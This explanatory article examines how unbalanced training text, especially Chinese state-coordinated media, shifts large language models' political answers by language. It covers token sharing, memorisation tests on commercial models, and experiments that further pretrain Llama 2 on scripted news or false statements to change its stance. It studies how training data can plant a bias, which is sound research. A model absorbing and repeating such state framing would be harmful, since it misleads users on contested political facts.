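# Ideological and linguistic bias in large language models trained on unbalanced text, with Chinese as the case

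## How language models acquire languages and opinions

A large language model is a program that produces text by predicting, piece by piece, how a passage is likely to continue. It learns to do this from an enormous collection of documents, and the same model usually works in many languages. Many models learn mostly from English text and far less from text in other languages, and some governments strongly influence what is published in their countries. Researchers have found that a model's answers on political subjects can change with the language of the question. They propose two causes, the text the model learned from and the later tuning that taught it how to answer. Chinese is the language they have studied most.

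Waight, Yang and colleagues, a group of scholars at American universities, asked ChatGPT in English whether China is a democracy, and it replied that China is not generally considered one (Fortune, 2026). The same question in Chinese got a different answer. In *State media control influences large language models* (2026), the scholars also put 70 questions about China to GPT-3.5, an older ChatGPT model, in both languages. Nine research assistants compared the answers in pairs, without knowing which answer belonged to which language, and judged the answer to the Chinese question more favourable to China's government 75.3% of the time. The study's companion website, *Model Audit*, shows a gap in the same direction for all nine models it covers, including newer ones such as GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7.

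### From text to chatbot

A language model processes text as *tokens*, which are short pieces of text. A token may be a whole common word, part of a rarer one, a single Chinese character or a fragment of one. Developers fix the list of tokens before training begins. *One Form to Transfer Them All* (2026), a study of multilingual training, uses a common method to build one list of 100,000 tokens for eight languages. The method starts from single bytes and repeatedly joins the most frequent pair of neighbours until the list is full. Frequent strings in well-represented languages become single tokens, while a sentence in a poorly represented language tends to break into many small ones. The extra tokens require more computation and take up more of the limited amount of text the model can process at once.

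Chinese has two standard scripts. Mainland China and Singapore mainly use simplified characters, while Taiwan, Hong Kong and Macau mainly use traditional ones. A sentence can have the same words and grammar in both, but computers store many of the characters under different codes, so the model receives partly different tokens. In *An Analysis of Chinese Censorship Bias in LLMs*, Ahmed, Knockel and Greenstadt (2025) used "Tell me about Xi Jinping" as one of their prompts for chatbots. Four of the prompt's ten Chinese characters differ between the simplified version (告诉我关于习近平的事) and the traditional one (告訴我關於習近平的事).

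The first and largest stage of training is *pretraining*. The model receives a passage, assigns a probability to every token that might come next, and then adjusts its *weights*, the billions of numbers that determine its output, so that the token that did come next becomes more probable. For a document of T tokens, training tries to make this quantity small:

L = − Σₜ log p(xₜ | x₁, …, xₜ₋₁), summed from t = 1 to T

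The sum is smallest, on average, when the predicted probabilities match the frequencies in the text. If seven in ten documents continue a phrase the same way, a model that fits them perfectly gives that continuation a probability of 0.7. The formula does not account for whether a statement is true, who wrote it, or whether all seven documents come from one press release. A model can therefore pick up opinions that nobody decided to teach it.

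Pretraining alone yields a *base model*, which continues text but does not reliably answer questions. Given a question, it may produce more questions, because web pages often list several together. *Post-training*, or tuning, turns it into the *tuned model* behind a chatbot. Developers show the model sample answers, and people or other models rate its attempts, so that it learns how to answer, what to refuse and what tone to take. Tuning can also change its political stance, so readers cannot tell from a chatbot's answer alone whether the stance came from pretraining or tuning. In a training experiment, Waight and colleagues gave every version of their model the same English-language tuning, so differences between versions had to come from the pretraining text.

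### One set of weights for many languages

A multilingual model uses the same weights for all its languages, so training on one language can change what the model does in another. One way this happens is through shared tokens. A name, a numeral or a Chinese character that also occurs in Japanese has a single entry in the model's vocabulary, and training on text in either language adjusts that entry.

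Controlled experiments support this account, at least for small models. *False Friends Are Not Foes* (2025) compares bilingual models for six language pairs, with four versions for each pair that differed in which tokens the languages shared. Any overlap helped the model apply in one language what it had learned in the other, and tokens with the same meaning in both helped most. *Once a Tree, Always a Tree?* (2026) reports a stricter test, in which a model trained on one language and then a second, with evidence for a grammatical rule only in the first. When the two vocabularies shared no tokens, transfer of the rule almost disappeared. Sharing 1,000 tokens was enough to restore it fully late in training.

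How far this effect extends is less certain. *Happiness is Sharing a Vocabulary* (2025) cites earlier studies that disagree about how much overlap helps, apparently because the effect varies by task. Findings about grammar also may not apply to political opinion. The closest evidence on opinion comes from Waight and colleagues, who further trained a model on simplified Chinese news scripted by the Chinese state. Its answers about China became more favourable, most of all in Chinese. Among the other languages and scripts they tested, the spillover was largest in traditional Chinese and Japanese and smaller in Korean. The three rank in the same order by how many tokens they share with simplified Chinese. English answers also shifted.

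A second route runs through the model's middle layers. Text passes through a stack of layers, each of which revises a long list of numbers called the hidden state, h. Normally only the last layer's state goes to the output step, p = softmax(W h), where the matrix W scores every token in the vocabulary and softmax converts the scores into probabilities. Researchers can apply the same step to a middle layer's state to see which words come out. Wendler and colleagues did this in 2024 with Llama 2, a Meta model whose pretraining text was 89.7% English. According to *Predicting Multilingual Classification and Translation Performance of LLMs with Cross-Lingual Alignment* (2026), they asked the model to translate words between two languages other than English, and the middle layers often produced the English word. English seemed to serve as an internal *pivot* between the two languages.

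Models can fall back on languages other than English. *What Language(s) Does Aya-23 Think In?* (2025) notes that Swallow (a version of Llama 2 adapted to Japanese) and LLM-jp fall back on the language that dominates their own training data. *Rethinking Pivot Programming Languages in Code Language Models* (2026) also interprets the literature as showing that a model's pivot language follows from the make-up of its training data.

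The claim that models "think in English" is too strong. *Lingua Franca or Probing Artifact?* (Bayazit, AlKhamissi and Bosselut, 2026) examined the same hidden states with several methods and got conflicting results. Applying the raw output step early made the middle layers look rather English. Comparing each hidden state with the typical states for each language showed less English and an earlier mixing of languages. The pull toward English also varied by model. It was strong in Llama 2, weaker in Aya-23 and weakest in Apertus, the most multilingual of the three. This matters for political audits, because Waight and colleagues treat English answers as a reasonable baseline for Chinese ones partly on the grounds that English acts as a pivot. That reason is somewhat weaker for models trained on more balanced text.

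### Ability, facts and stance

A model may be less capable in one language than in another, give different facts in it, or take a different stance in it. These gaps have different causes and probably need different remedies, but critics often call a model "worse" or "biased" in a language without saying which gap they mean.

A model can perform poorly in a language even when it represents the correct concept internally. *The Translation Barrier Hypothesis* (2025) tracks a word-translation task through the layers of models and finds that they often reach the correct concept at an intermediate layer, in a language other than the one requested, but then fail to translate it into the requested language.

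Waight and colleagues studied factual gaps using a subject with little politics in it, childhood vaccination schedules. They collected 1,128 entries from the schedules of 59 countries and asked GPT-4, GPT-4o and Claude Opus, in each country's main language, at what age a child should get the dose. In every language, the most common answer was the age on the American schedule. For the 487 entries where a country departs from American practice, they estimate that GPT-4o gave the country's own schedule 8% of the time if the country is home to 60% of its language's speakers, and 16.8% of the time if it is home to 98%. Answers in a language spoken almost entirely in one country thus reflect more of that country's facts, but American facts still predominate.

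The clearest example of a difference in stance comes from Ahmed and colleagues, who asked ChatGPT about the Uyghurs, a mostly Muslim people in north-western China. When they asked in simplified characters, the chatbot described farming, music and festivals, and ended by mentioning "some tense relations between Uyghurs and Han people". When they asked in traditional characters, it described surveillance, camps, forced assimilation and genocide. The prompt had the same wording and grammar in both scripts, so a clumsy translation cannot explain the difference.

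The Uyghur case also shows that facts and stance are hard to separate in practice. The milder answer differs mainly in what it omits. The model may never have learned about the camps from text in simplified characters, or it may have learned about them and not mentioned them. A direct follow-up question in the same script would help to tell these apart. Weak command of a language can make this harder, because the model may rely on stock phrases, which in some languages are the government's.

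### When one producer dominates a subject

In China, the Communist Party's Publicity Department issues scripted articles, which both party and commercial newspapers print. It is also reportedly involved in Xuexi Qiangguo, an app that carries approved news. Censors delete or block unwelcome material, and many writers and platforms withhold it themselves. Waight and colleagues use the term *state-coordinated media* for news that the state has scripted or selected. They avoid the word "propaganda", which people also use just to attack outlets they dislike.

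Such a system can strongly influence a model even when its output is a tiny part of the training text. Suppose, as an invented example, that independent writers have published 20,000 documents about a country's parliament in English and 500 in the national language. If the state news agency adds 400 articles in each language, it accounts for 2% of the English documents (400 of 20,400) and 44% of those in the national language (400 of 900). If 200 of the 500 independent documents were critical and censors remove 150 of them, the agency's share in the national language rises to 53% (400 of 750), while the critical share falls from 22% to 7%. In a collection of ten million documents, the agency's 800 articles would make up less than 0.01% of the total and be easy to overlook.

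The agency's influence on the model's answers in the national language depends on how much the model carries over between the two languages. With no carry-over, those answers would draw only on the national-language training text, 53% of which comes from the agency. With full carry-over, they would draw on the training text in both languages, about 4% of which comes from the agency. Real models fall somewhere between, and tuning may then shift the answers in either direction.

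Waight and colleagues expect an institution to have the most influence when it produces a critical mass of text on a subject, phrases its key ideas consistently, and writes in a language that is both scarce in the training data and largely confined to one country. Consistent phrasing matters because models memorise a string more readily the more often it recurs. Chinese meets the last condition only in part, because it is not a small language and people in Taiwan, Hong Kong and Singapore also write it. The argument for Chinese therefore depends more on subject than on total volume, since state wording is much more common in documents about leaders and party bodies than in those about football or the weather.

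### Ideological bias without an agreed neutral point

Ideological bias can be defined as a systematic difference in stance, over many questions, either between two conditions or relative to a stated viewpoint. The conditions might be two languages, two developers' models, or one model before and after tuning. If s(q, a) is the stance of the answer to question q under condition a, the bias between conditions a and b is the average of s(q, a) − s(q, b) over all the questions. This definition does not require an unbiased answer that everyone accepts. There is no such answer on whether China is a democracy, for example, because the Chinese Communist Party has its own concept of "people's democracy", which a liberal critic will reject.

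*How pro-China are Chinese models?* (Ozerov, 2026), an analysis for the testing company Vals AI, judges answers from a stated viewpoint. An answer has a "pro-China lean" if it agrees with official Chinese positions, portrays the Chinese government positively from a Western liberal-democratic perspective, or sides with government authority on a question of values. Readers who do not share that perspective can still see what the score measures. However, the definition also counts a true statement as lean whenever it agrees with the Chinese government's position.

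Comparing languages avoids that difficulty but measures only the gap between answers. It cannot show which answer is at fault, and an official in Beijing could blame the English one. The gap can also be small because both answers lean strongly the same way. In *Model Audit*, the Chinese answers of DeepSeek V4 Pro, a Chinese model, were more favourable to China than its English answers only 59% of the time, where 50% would mean no difference, because the English answers were already strongly favourable. Measuring even-handedness, which some developers aim for, also requires a reference point. Anthropic gives its Claude models a score of 94% on its own even-handedness test, as Osmonbekov reported in *‘Multi-part case study on China’s media’ finds that AI models can’t hallucinate* (2026), but someone first has to decide which positions count as the sides.

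## What the training text contains

Commercial developers do not disclose their models' training text, so outsiders cannot look up how much Chinese text, or how much state text, went into ChatGPT or Claude. Developers were somewhat more open about older models. Meta reported that 89.7% of Llama 2's training text was English, and Waight and colleagues describe the Chinese portion as very small. For current models, the evidence comes from public collections of web text and from tests of what a finished model can recite.

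### How much Chinese there is

The best-known public source is Common Crawl, an archive of pages that automated programs copy from the web. By February 2024 it held text from more than 250 billion pages. The June 2026 crawl alone covers 2.10 billion pages from 40.8 million hosts, according to Common Crawl (2026). Despite its size, the archive is not representative. The Mozilla Foundation (2024) explains that the crawling software gives priority to sites that many other sites link to, and that coverage leans strongly toward English.

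Common Crawl measures language shares with a program that recognises 160 languages and counts each page under its main language. Its statistics on Hugging Face, a site for sharing models and data, also list the character encodings of pages, which give a rough minimum for the Chinese share. In a crawl from 2018, about 1.4% of pages used encodings designed for Chinese. Some 84% of all pages used UTF-8, which works for every language, so the actual Chinese share was presumably much higher. Pages in mainland Chinese encodings outnumbered pages in encodings for traditional characters by about 14 to 1.

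Estimates for the web as a whole vary widely. The lowest comes from W3Techs, a company that surveys websites. The Next Web's *China’s new AI bottleneck isn’t chips* (2026) cites its figure for Chinese, and W3Techs' *Historical trends in the usage statistics of content languages for websites* (2026) gives the one for English. *WWW State of Multilingualism*, from OBDILCI, an observatory that studies languages online, gives a much higher estimate. Voronoi's *Visualizing the Most Used Languages on the Internet* gives somewhat older data on the number of speakers.

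| What the source counts | Chinese | English |
|---|---|---|
| Speakers (Voronoi) | 1.11 billion | 1.13 billion |
| Websites, August 2026 (The Next Web and W3Techs) | 1.3% | 49.5% |
| Pages on the whole web (OBDILCI) | 19.04% | 20.08% |
| Pages on the most visited sites (OBDILCI) | 2.77% | 21.77% |

The two languages have almost the same number of speakers, but W3Techs counts about 38 times as many websites in English. The 1.3% is the Chinese share of websites, not of "web content" as news reports often say, and a site counts once whether it has ten pages or ten million. By page count, Chinese is almost level with English, but its share drops again on the most visited sites. Chinese text may therefore be fairly common on the web but scarce in the part that a crawler is most likely to collect.

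Even a small share of the training data can contain a lot of text. CulturaX, an open training collection derived from Common Crawl, has 6.3 trillion tokens in 167 languages, and 189,486,611 of its documents are in Chinese.

### Matching state news against the web

State material reaches these collections. Ahmed, Knockel and Greenstadt searched Common Crawl for 326 Chinese government and state-media domains and found content from 325 of them, according to a summary by Lantern. But a domain search misses state text copied onto other sites, and it does not measure how much of the Chinese material comes from the state.

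Waight and colleagues measured how much state-coordinated media CulturaX contains by comparing the text of every Chinese document in it with two sets of such media. The first set came from 530,694 newspaper articles published between 2012 and 2022. Earlier research by some of the same scholars had predicted that these articles came from government scripts, so the set may include some that no official scripted. Removing duplicates left 423,134 articles. The second set was 198,872 articles from the Xuexi Qiangguo app, nearly all of them distinct.

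They split each document into words, listed every run of five consecutive words, and calculated how similar the lists were:

similarity = (a · b) / (|a| |b|)

Here a and b record how often each five-word run occurs in the two documents. If no run occurs twice in the same document, the formula reduces to k / √(mn), where m and n are the numbers of runs in the two documents and k is the number they share. The researchers counted a pair as a match if it scored at least 0.2. Two 504-word texts have 500 runs each, so they would need to share at least 100 to match. The measure is stricter for long web pages, because a page that reprints an entire article word for word still scores below 0.2 if it is more than 25 times as long as the article.

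The cut-off was based on a check in which two research assistants read sample pairs and judged whether one text had copied from the other or both had copied from a third. For pairs scoring between 0.2 and 0.3, one assistant found copying in 85.6% of cases and the other in 94.8%. Judgments were less reliable for pairs scoring below 0.2.

The search matched 3.1 million documents, or 1.64% of the Chinese portion. The rate was close to that average for documents about football or the weather, but ranged from 3.28% to 23.98% for those that mention political leaders or institutions. It was highest for plenums, the full meetings of the Party's Central Committee. The plenum figure may partly reflect how the topic was defined, because a document had to contain the Chinese terms for "Communist Party", "Central Committee" and "plenary session", and people who use all three are often already writing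 in an official register. Even so, nearly a quarter of the plenum documents a model would learn from in this collection share long stretches of wording with state-coordinated news.

Most of the matched pages are not reprints of state articles. Many share only some paragraphs or a standard official phrase with one. When the assistants judged whether the two texts in a pair had the same main subject, they most often answered that at least one text had no main subject, typically because the web page combined several pieces of content. A match therefore shows that a page contains state wording, but the page may not support the state. For example, a foreign news report that quotes a communiqué at length could match.

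The matches are also spread across many sites. Only 12.2% came from a known Chinese government or news site, compared with 7.64% of all Chinese documents in CulturaX. The search covered 3,383 news sites and may have missed others, so the true share is probably higher. The site with the most matches belongs to the Party's Beijing committee, followed by the sites of the Xinhua news agency and the central government. But the top ten also include a biotech company, a machinery manufacturer and a site for reading fiction. Together the ten account for less than 1% of the matches. A developer who blocked every official domain would therefore remove only a small part of the state's wording.

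Waight and colleagues compare the 1.64% with the share of documents from Chinese Wikipedia's web addresses, which is 0.0402%. The first share is about 41 times the second, a figure they repeat in *State media control impacts the output of U.S.-based LLMs*, their Good Authority article for general readers. The comparison is uneven because they counted state wording wherever it appeared but counted Wikipedia text only at Wikipedia's own addresses. Other sites copy Wikipedia, and when the makers of CulturaX removed duplicates, they may have kept a copy from another site.

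For a fairer comparison, the researchers matched the text of 745,640 Wikipedia articles against CulturaX by the same five-word method and found matches in 0.13% of documents, as reported in the study's supplement. Matches with state-coordinated media, from a reference set of similar size, were still about 12 times as common.

In another respect, the 1.64% is too low, because it covers only news that the state scripted or selected for one app and leaves out most of what state-run outlets publish. When the researchers used 7.2 million Xinhua articles and 89,793 transcripts from the main evening news on state television, the match rates were higher on every subject, including football and weather. Xinhua also publishes many reports with no political message, so this broader measure reflects who supplies the news more than it reflects propaganda.

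### What commercial models can recite

CulturaX is only a stand-in for the training text of commercial models, and OpenAI or Anthropic could have recognised state wording and filtered it out. To test this, Waight and colleagues relied on models sometimes memorising passages of their training text, which they will complete if given the opening words. The study cites an estimate that GPT-J, an older open model, memorised about 1% of its training text. Larger models memorise more, and a passage is more likely to be memorised the more often it recurs.

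They therefore looked for phrases that a model would be likely to have memorised if it had seen them. They used lasso regression, a statistical procedure that keeps only the most informative of many candidates, to select 1,000 sequences of 20 words that best distinguished state-coordinated media from the rest of CulturaX. They used the same procedure to select about as many sequences typical of the other documents. They then gave five commercial models the first ten words of each sequence and compared each continuation with the real ending.

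The researchers measured memorisation by edit distance, the number of characters one must insert, delete or replace to turn one text into the other, divided by the length of the longer text. Zero means an exact copy. They counted anything below 0.4 as memorised, which is fairly generous. For example, one state phrase refers to countries that wish to develop faster while keeping their independence. A model wrote of countries that wish to develop while keeping their own unique culture, and this counted as memorised at a distance of 0.37. Other completions were exact. Given the opening of a standard sentence about Xi Jinping's political doctrine, a model supplied the "Four Consciousnesses", the "Four Confidences" and the "Two Upholds", all slogans of Party loyalty, in the right order.

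The five models (GPT-3.5 Instruct, GPT-4, GPT-4o, Claude Opus and Claude Sonnet) completed between 3% and almost 10% of the state phrases, at least as high a rate as for the ordinary web phrases. The comparison puts the state phrases at a disadvantage, because the ordinary ones include legal boilerplate that many sites repeat, such as notices that a website does not endorse the articles it reprints. These figures exclude refusals, which averaged 63 for the state phrases and 40 for the others.

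A slogan is a weak test of whether a model has seen state news articles, because it could have learned the "Four Confidences" from any page that uses official language. The supplement therefore includes a stricter test. The researchers took 6,499 scripted articles that at least 30 newspapers had printed on the same day, chose three consecutive sentences from each at random, and gave the models the first half of each passage. The models produced 50 near-copies, of 37 different passages. Claude Opus produced 26 of them, GPT-3.5 Instruct ten, GPT-4o nine, GPT-4 four and Claude Sonnet one.

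Some of these passages are formulaic, such as Xi's condolences to Lebanon after the 2020 explosion in Beirut. Others contain details that are hard to guess. Given the start of a 2015 report on an interest-rate cut, GPT-4 continued with the correct new rates, 5.1% for one-year loans and 2.25% for deposits. Many outlets reported those rates, so the model may not have learned them from the scripted version. Still, the passages together make it unlikely that the developers had filtered out all such text. They cannot show how much of it remained, because the scholars chose articles that were unusually widespread.

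The five models are now old, and the scholars have repeated the phrase test on ten newer ones for the study's website. *Memorization Evidence* lists these as Claude Opus 4.6 and 4.7, GPT-5.4 and 5.5, Gemini 3.1 Pro, Grok 4 and 4.3, DeepSeek V3.2 and V4 Pro, and Qwen3-Max. Messing, a co-author, writes that the newer models completed state phrases at much higher rates than the old ones, and at rates at least as high as those for general web text.

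Part of the increase may come from changes in the test. Newer models often begin with a comment or repeat the prompt, so the researchers now search the whole reply for the best-matching stretch instead of comparing only its beginning. They used this method for both old and new models, but the new models could write up to 256 tokens and the old ones only 64, so the new models' replies could contain more text to search for a match. The researchers also told the new models to continue the text without comment. A real increase is still likely, because larger models generally memorise more. The comparison between state phrases and ordinary ones is more reliable, because each model was tested on both in the same way.

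### Why state text is so common

State text has an advantage because it is free to read. According to Waight and colleagues, state-owned outlets often have no paywalls and have escaped the financial pressure that has weakened newspapers in democracies. Meanwhile, independent publishers are making their work harder to collect. *AI-Amplified Narratives* (2026), by the Washington think tank FDD, notes that the *New York Times* has sued to stop AI companies from using its articles without payment, and that many large Western news sites block the companies' crawlers.

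A single state script can also appear in dozens of newspapers on the same day, and its wording then spreads to company websites, local government notices and online discussion. According to the supplement to Waight and colleagues, crawlers probably pick up state text more often from this reuse than from the outlets that had to print the script. Repeated state text remained in CulturaX after deduplication, presumably because the same paragraphs appear on pages that otherwise differ.

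Censorship raises the state's share further. The 24% for plenums reflects both what the state published and what censors removed, but nobody can separate the two effects because the collection doesn't include deleted articles.

A government can affect training text this way without having language models in mind. The scripts in the collection date from 2012 onward and were written for people to read. In Good Authority, the scholars say they have no evidence that governments deliberately tried to influence models in the past, though they expect some to try.

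### The complaint that there is too little Chinese

Critics in China increasingly warn that a shortage of good Chinese text could hold back the country's AI as much as the lack of advanced chips, The Next Web reports. Yu Xiaohui, who heads the state-affiliated China Academy of Information and Communications Technology, has said that competition in AI also depends on "high-quality data supply systems". Sun Maosong, a computer scientist at Tsinghua University, wants the authorities to digitise historical archives, old manuscripts, scientific literature and regional dialects.

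Competition from English explains only part of the shortage of Chinese training text, which also has domestic causes. The owners of WeChat and Douyin, two of China's largest platforms, do not share their data with outside developers, who must train on poorer sources. Book publishers have also begun to resist. Huaxia Publishing House, for example, printed a warning in a new translation forbidding the use of the text to train AI.

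The complaint also extends to values. A model trained on little Chinese text about a subject may fall back on what it learned from English text, including the writers' assumptions. The models' preference for the American vaccination schedule is evidence that this happens with facts. It is reasonable to suspect the same of views on family, religion or government, although the vaccination example does not establish it. The objection is fair and does not depend on approving of China's censorship, since someone in Taiwan could raise it too. It is also consistent with the findings about state media, because one producer can dominate a small body of text more easily than a large one.

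Whether more Chinese text would help depends on what people add. In June 2026 China's National Data Administration announced a plan to build validated training datasets by 2028 for fields including manufacturing, energy, health care, finance, farming and self-driving cars. Such data could make models more useful in Chinese without much changing their sources on political leaders. Old manuscripts and dialect recordings would add more of Chinese culture, but they too contain little about the present government.

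Open collections of Chinese text already exist, and they include both ordinary people's writing and state-selected news. Waight and colleagues used the *NLP Chinese Corpus* for ordinary people's questions from two Chinese question-and-answer sites. They took the 198,872 state-selected news articles from Xuexi Qiangguo from another collection, MNBVC, where they are in a folder labelled "gov". A developer who uses all of MNBVC to make up for the shortage of Chinese text will also train the model on those articles.

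State wording appears in 24% of the documents about plenums. To halve that share by adding text, a developer would have to double the number of documents on the subject, and all the new ones would have to be free of state wording. Few of them could come from mainland news sites. Writers in Taiwan, Hong Kong, Singapore and the diaspora could provide some, but they have political leanings of their own. A developer could also remove the documents that contain state wording or give them less weight, but this risks losing ordinary information about how China's government works.

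### From presence to influence

Finding state wording in a collection does not show that it changes a model's answers. Developers filter and reweight web text before training without disclosing how, and later tuning may override what the model learned. A model can also recite a slogan without endorsing it. For example, a model that can complete the "Two Upholds" may, when asked about them, describe them as a demand for loyalty to Xi.

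A favourable answer in Chinese would not be enough to show that the scripts caused it. Waight and colleagues acknowledge that Chinese text with no state involvement may be more favourable to China than English text is, because of who writes it. Separating the two explanations requires training the same model on different Chinese texts and comparing the answers.

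## Experiments that change the training text

### Two encyclopedias

Yang and Roberts, two of Waight's co-authors, tried an early version of such a comparison in *Censorship of Online Encyclopedias* (2021). They compared what the same simple program learned from two Chinese encyclopedias, Wikipedia and Baidu Baike. The Chinese government has blocked Chinese Wikipedia since 2015. Baidu Baike is open to mainland readers, but Baidu reviews every edit before publication, editors must register under their real names, and pages on subjects such as national leaders may cite only government media. In 2019 Baidu Baike had 16 million entries, 16 times as many as Chinese Wikipedia, and its size made it attractive to developers of Chinese-language software.

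The program turns each word into a list of 300 numbers, called a *word embedding*, so that words from similar contexts get similar lists. The cosine of the angle between two lists measures how closely the program associates the words. For a word t, Yang and Roberts calculated:

lean(t) = average cos(t, positive words) − average cos(t, negative words)

They did this for groups of related words, such as those about democracy, using two sets of positive and negative words. The first set reflects the Party's themes, with stability and prosperity as positive and chaos and decline as negative. The second comes from a general dictionary of Chinese words of praise and criticism. The table gives the difference in lean between the encyclopedias, divided by the standard deviation. By convention, 0.5 is a medium difference and 0.8 a large one. A negative number means Baidu Baike was less favourable than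 Wikipedia.

| Words about | Stability against chaos | General praise against criticism |
|---|---|---|
| Democracy | −0.50 | −0.56 |
| Freedom | −0.62 | 0.06 |
| Collective action, such as protest | −0.66 | −0.09 |
| Social control | 0.70 | 0.68 |
| The Communist Party | 1.05 | 1.39 |

The Baidu Baike embeddings thus placed freedom and protest closer to chaos, but not closer to negative words in general. Embeddings from the *People's Daily*, the Party newspaper, differed from Wikipedia's in much the same way. The results for dissidents were less clear. Yang and Roberts expected the Baidu Baike embeddings to place dissidents closer to negative words than Wikipedia's did, but on the general list they did not, probably because Baidu Baike contains so little about dissidents. Of 18 dissidents, 12 had more pages linking to them on Wikipedia than on Baidu Baike, even though Wikipedia is much smaller.

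They also trained programs to label news headlines as positive or negative, changing only the embeddings. The programs were about equally accurate overall but made different errors. One program using Baidu Baike embeddings labelled a headline about Taiwan's president hoping that Hong Kong could enjoy democracy as negative, while the matching program using Wikipedia embeddings and the human labellers labelled it positive. For headlines about freedom, the gap between the two sets of embeddings was 0.13 in the simplest type of program and 0.04 in the most accurate type.

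Yang and Roberts acknowledge that they could not isolate the effect of censorship, because the encyclopedias also differ in their contributors and coverage. They tested word associations and headline labels rather than answers to questions.

### Partisan text in English

Feng, Park and colleagues (2023), in *From Pretraining Data to Language Models to Downstream Tasks*, continued the pretraining of existing models on additional text, a method closer to that of the later work on China. The models were RoBERTa and GPT-2, both old and small by current standards, and the text came from left-leaning, centrist and right-leaning news sites and Reddit forums. The researchers then tested the models with the 62 statements of the political compass, a popular quiz that places people between −10 and 10 on an economic and a social scale.

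Left-leaning text generally moved the models left, and right-leaning text moved them right. In the most striking case, RoBERTa went from 2.97 to −3.03 on the social scale, where higher numbers are more conservative, after training on left-leaning Reddit posts. Most shifts were much smaller, and training on more text or making more passes through it did not push the model to the extremes. The quiz is also a crude measure because, as Feng and colleagues note, its scoring system is unclear and it focuses on Western debates.

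Some later experiments changed the tuning examples instead. *The World as Viewed by 136 Countries* (Li, Haider and colleagues, 2026) cites a 2024 experiment in which a small number of slanted examples changed a model's positions on other topics too. Examples can have this effect even when their slant isn't obvious. *Innocuous-Seeming Data, Latent Ideology* (2026) describes models tuned on professional advice about investment portfolios, revenue forecasts and pricing. Their views on subjects outside economics shifted about three-quarters as far as those of models tuned on openly ideological economics text.

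### Three kinds of Chinese text

Waight and colleagues further pretrained an existing model on Chinese text because they could not alter the training text of a commercial model, and training many models from scratch costs too much. They chose Llama 2 13b, which has 13 billion weights and fits on a single graphics processor. Its original training text contained so little Chinese that it probably did not include the scripts.

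The researchers prepared three sets of Chinese documents:

- **Scripted news:** a sample of the scripted newspaper articles described earlier.
- **Unscripted news:** other articles from the same 46 official and commercial newspapers. The state controls these papers but had not scripted these articles.
- **General web text:** a random sample from CulturaX, without any documents that closely resembled state-coordinated media.

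They paired each scripted article with an unscripted one of similar length, from the same year and on the same broad topic. They excluded about an eighth of the scripted articles because these had no suitable match, which left 41,517 articles in each news set. They matched the web documents to the scripted articles by length only.

The researchers then trained a separate copy of Llama 2 on each set for 1,000 steps of 64 examples, with at most 512 tokens per example. They saved a version every 100 steps, or 6,400 examples. The full run used 64,000 examples, which is more than the number of articles, presumably because the software split long articles or used some of them twice. The researchers then tuned every saved version and the original model on the same 6,706 instructions with sample responses, mostly in English.

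Each version then answered 828 questions about six countries, including 144 about China. GPT-4o, an OpenAI model, compared each answer with the original model's answer and chose the one more favourable to the country. When a version had been trained on only 6,400 scripted examples, GPT-4o chose its answers to questions about China, asked in Chinese, almost 80% of the time. Training on unscripted news and web text also raised this rate above 50%, but by less. Answers about the other five countries changed much less, so the training had not simply made the model more positive about every government.

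The study prints sample answers, which the table paraphrases. The three retrained versions had each received 64,000 examples.

| Further training | Is China an autocracy? | Are Chinese local elections fair and just? |
|---|---|---|
| None | Yes, power is concentrated in the central government | To a certain extent |
| Web text | Yes, a unitary state led by the Communist Party | Yes, voting is free in a multi-party system |
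| Unscripted news | No, a socialist state with a hybrid system | Yes, but candidates need government approval, among other problems |
| Scripted news | No, a democratic country with a "people's democracy" | Yes, and the government severely punishes misconduct |

The answers about autocracy follow the overall ranking, but on elections the web-text version was more flattering than the unscripted-news version. A win rate also counts a slightly warmer answer the same as a complete reversal. As a check, the researchers had GPT-4o rate each answer on its own as positive about China or not, and scripted news again had the largest effect.

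### Spillover into other languages

The spillover was stronger into traditional Chinese, Japanese and Korean than into Vietnamese, Russian and Spanish. This pattern fits the idea that opinions spread between languages through shared tokens. But the researchers did not vary the number of shared tokens while holding the language fixed, and simplified and traditional Chinese share far more than tokens.

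The spillover into traditional Chinese is compatible with the Uyghur example from Ahmed and colleagues, in which ChatGPT was much more critical in traditional characters. ChatGPT has probably also learned from text written in Taiwan and Hong Kong, whereas the extra text in this experiment contained nothing comparable to offset the scripts.

### What the unscripted news rules out

The other two sets help test more ordinary explanations for the result. Chinese text in general may be more favorable to China than English text is, and the web text shows that this accounts for part of the change. Newspaper prose, or news about Chinese politics, might also be enough to produce the effect. But the unscripted articles match the scripted ones in type of newspaper, year, length and broad topic, so these factors cannot easily explain why the scripts had more influence. The most likely remaining cause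 is the scripts' content and wording.

Waight and colleagues acknowledge that the matching is not exact. It uses categories as broad as "local politics", and a scripted article in that category may well mention Xi or the Party more often than the article it is matched with. The extra effect of scripting could therefore come partly from the choice of subject, although the state makes that choice too.

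The gap between the two kinds of news also measures only part of the state's influence, because censors and cautious editors shape unscripted articles too, and any misclassified articles would make the two sets more alike. The experiment included no Chinese-language news from outside state control, such as Taiwanese newspapers, which would have helped to show how much of the remaining effect comes from the state.

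### How closely this resembles commercial training

The largest difference from commercial training is probably the order of the text. The scripts came last in Llama 2's pretraining, and a model tends to retain more of its recent training text because each new adjustment partly overwrites earlier ones. This last stretch also contained only scripted documents.

A rapid change is not surprising under such conditions. *Layer of Truth* (2025) describes similar training on false statements. When all the added text was false, the model's preference visibly shifted after about 100,000 tokens, and beliefs tended to flip suddenly instead of changing gradually. By comparison, the first 6,400 examples in the China experiment could have contained up to 3.3 million tokens.

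Smaller amounts of altered text may have much less effect. *Train Once, Answer All* (2025) found that altering 0.001% of the text in continued pretraining generally had no measurable effect on a model's behaviour, though larger changes did. Suppose that Chinese makes up 5% of a commercial collection and contains state wording at the same rate as in CulturaX, 1.64%. State wording would then occur in about 0.08% of all documents, which is well above 0.001% but far below the share in the China experiment. The effect on a commercial model could therefore be real but much smaller than an 80% win rate.

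The researchers also did not adjust all the model's weights. To save computing power they used *LoRA*, a method that keeps each original table of weights W fixed and adds a correction made from two much smaller tables:

W′ = W + BA

If W has 5,000 rows and 5,000 columns, it contains 25 million numbers. At the *rank* used here, 32, B has 32 columns and A has 32 rows, so training adjusts only 320,000 numbers. This limits how training can change the model. The results were largely the same at rank 8, which is even more restrictive, but the study did not compare LoRA with ordinary training of all the weights. LoRA could therefore have made the effect larger or smaller.

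Llama 2's weak Chinese was useful for the experiment but makes the result harder to generalise. A few thousand articles could strongly influence a model trained on little other Chinese, but commercial models are trained on far more. The researchers repeated the experiment with a newer model, Llama 3.1 8b, and again found that scripted news made answers more favourable to China and that the effect spilled over into other languages. The effect is therefore not peculiar to Llama 2. However, the newer model is even smaller, with 8 billion weights, so the replication does not show how a very large model would respond.

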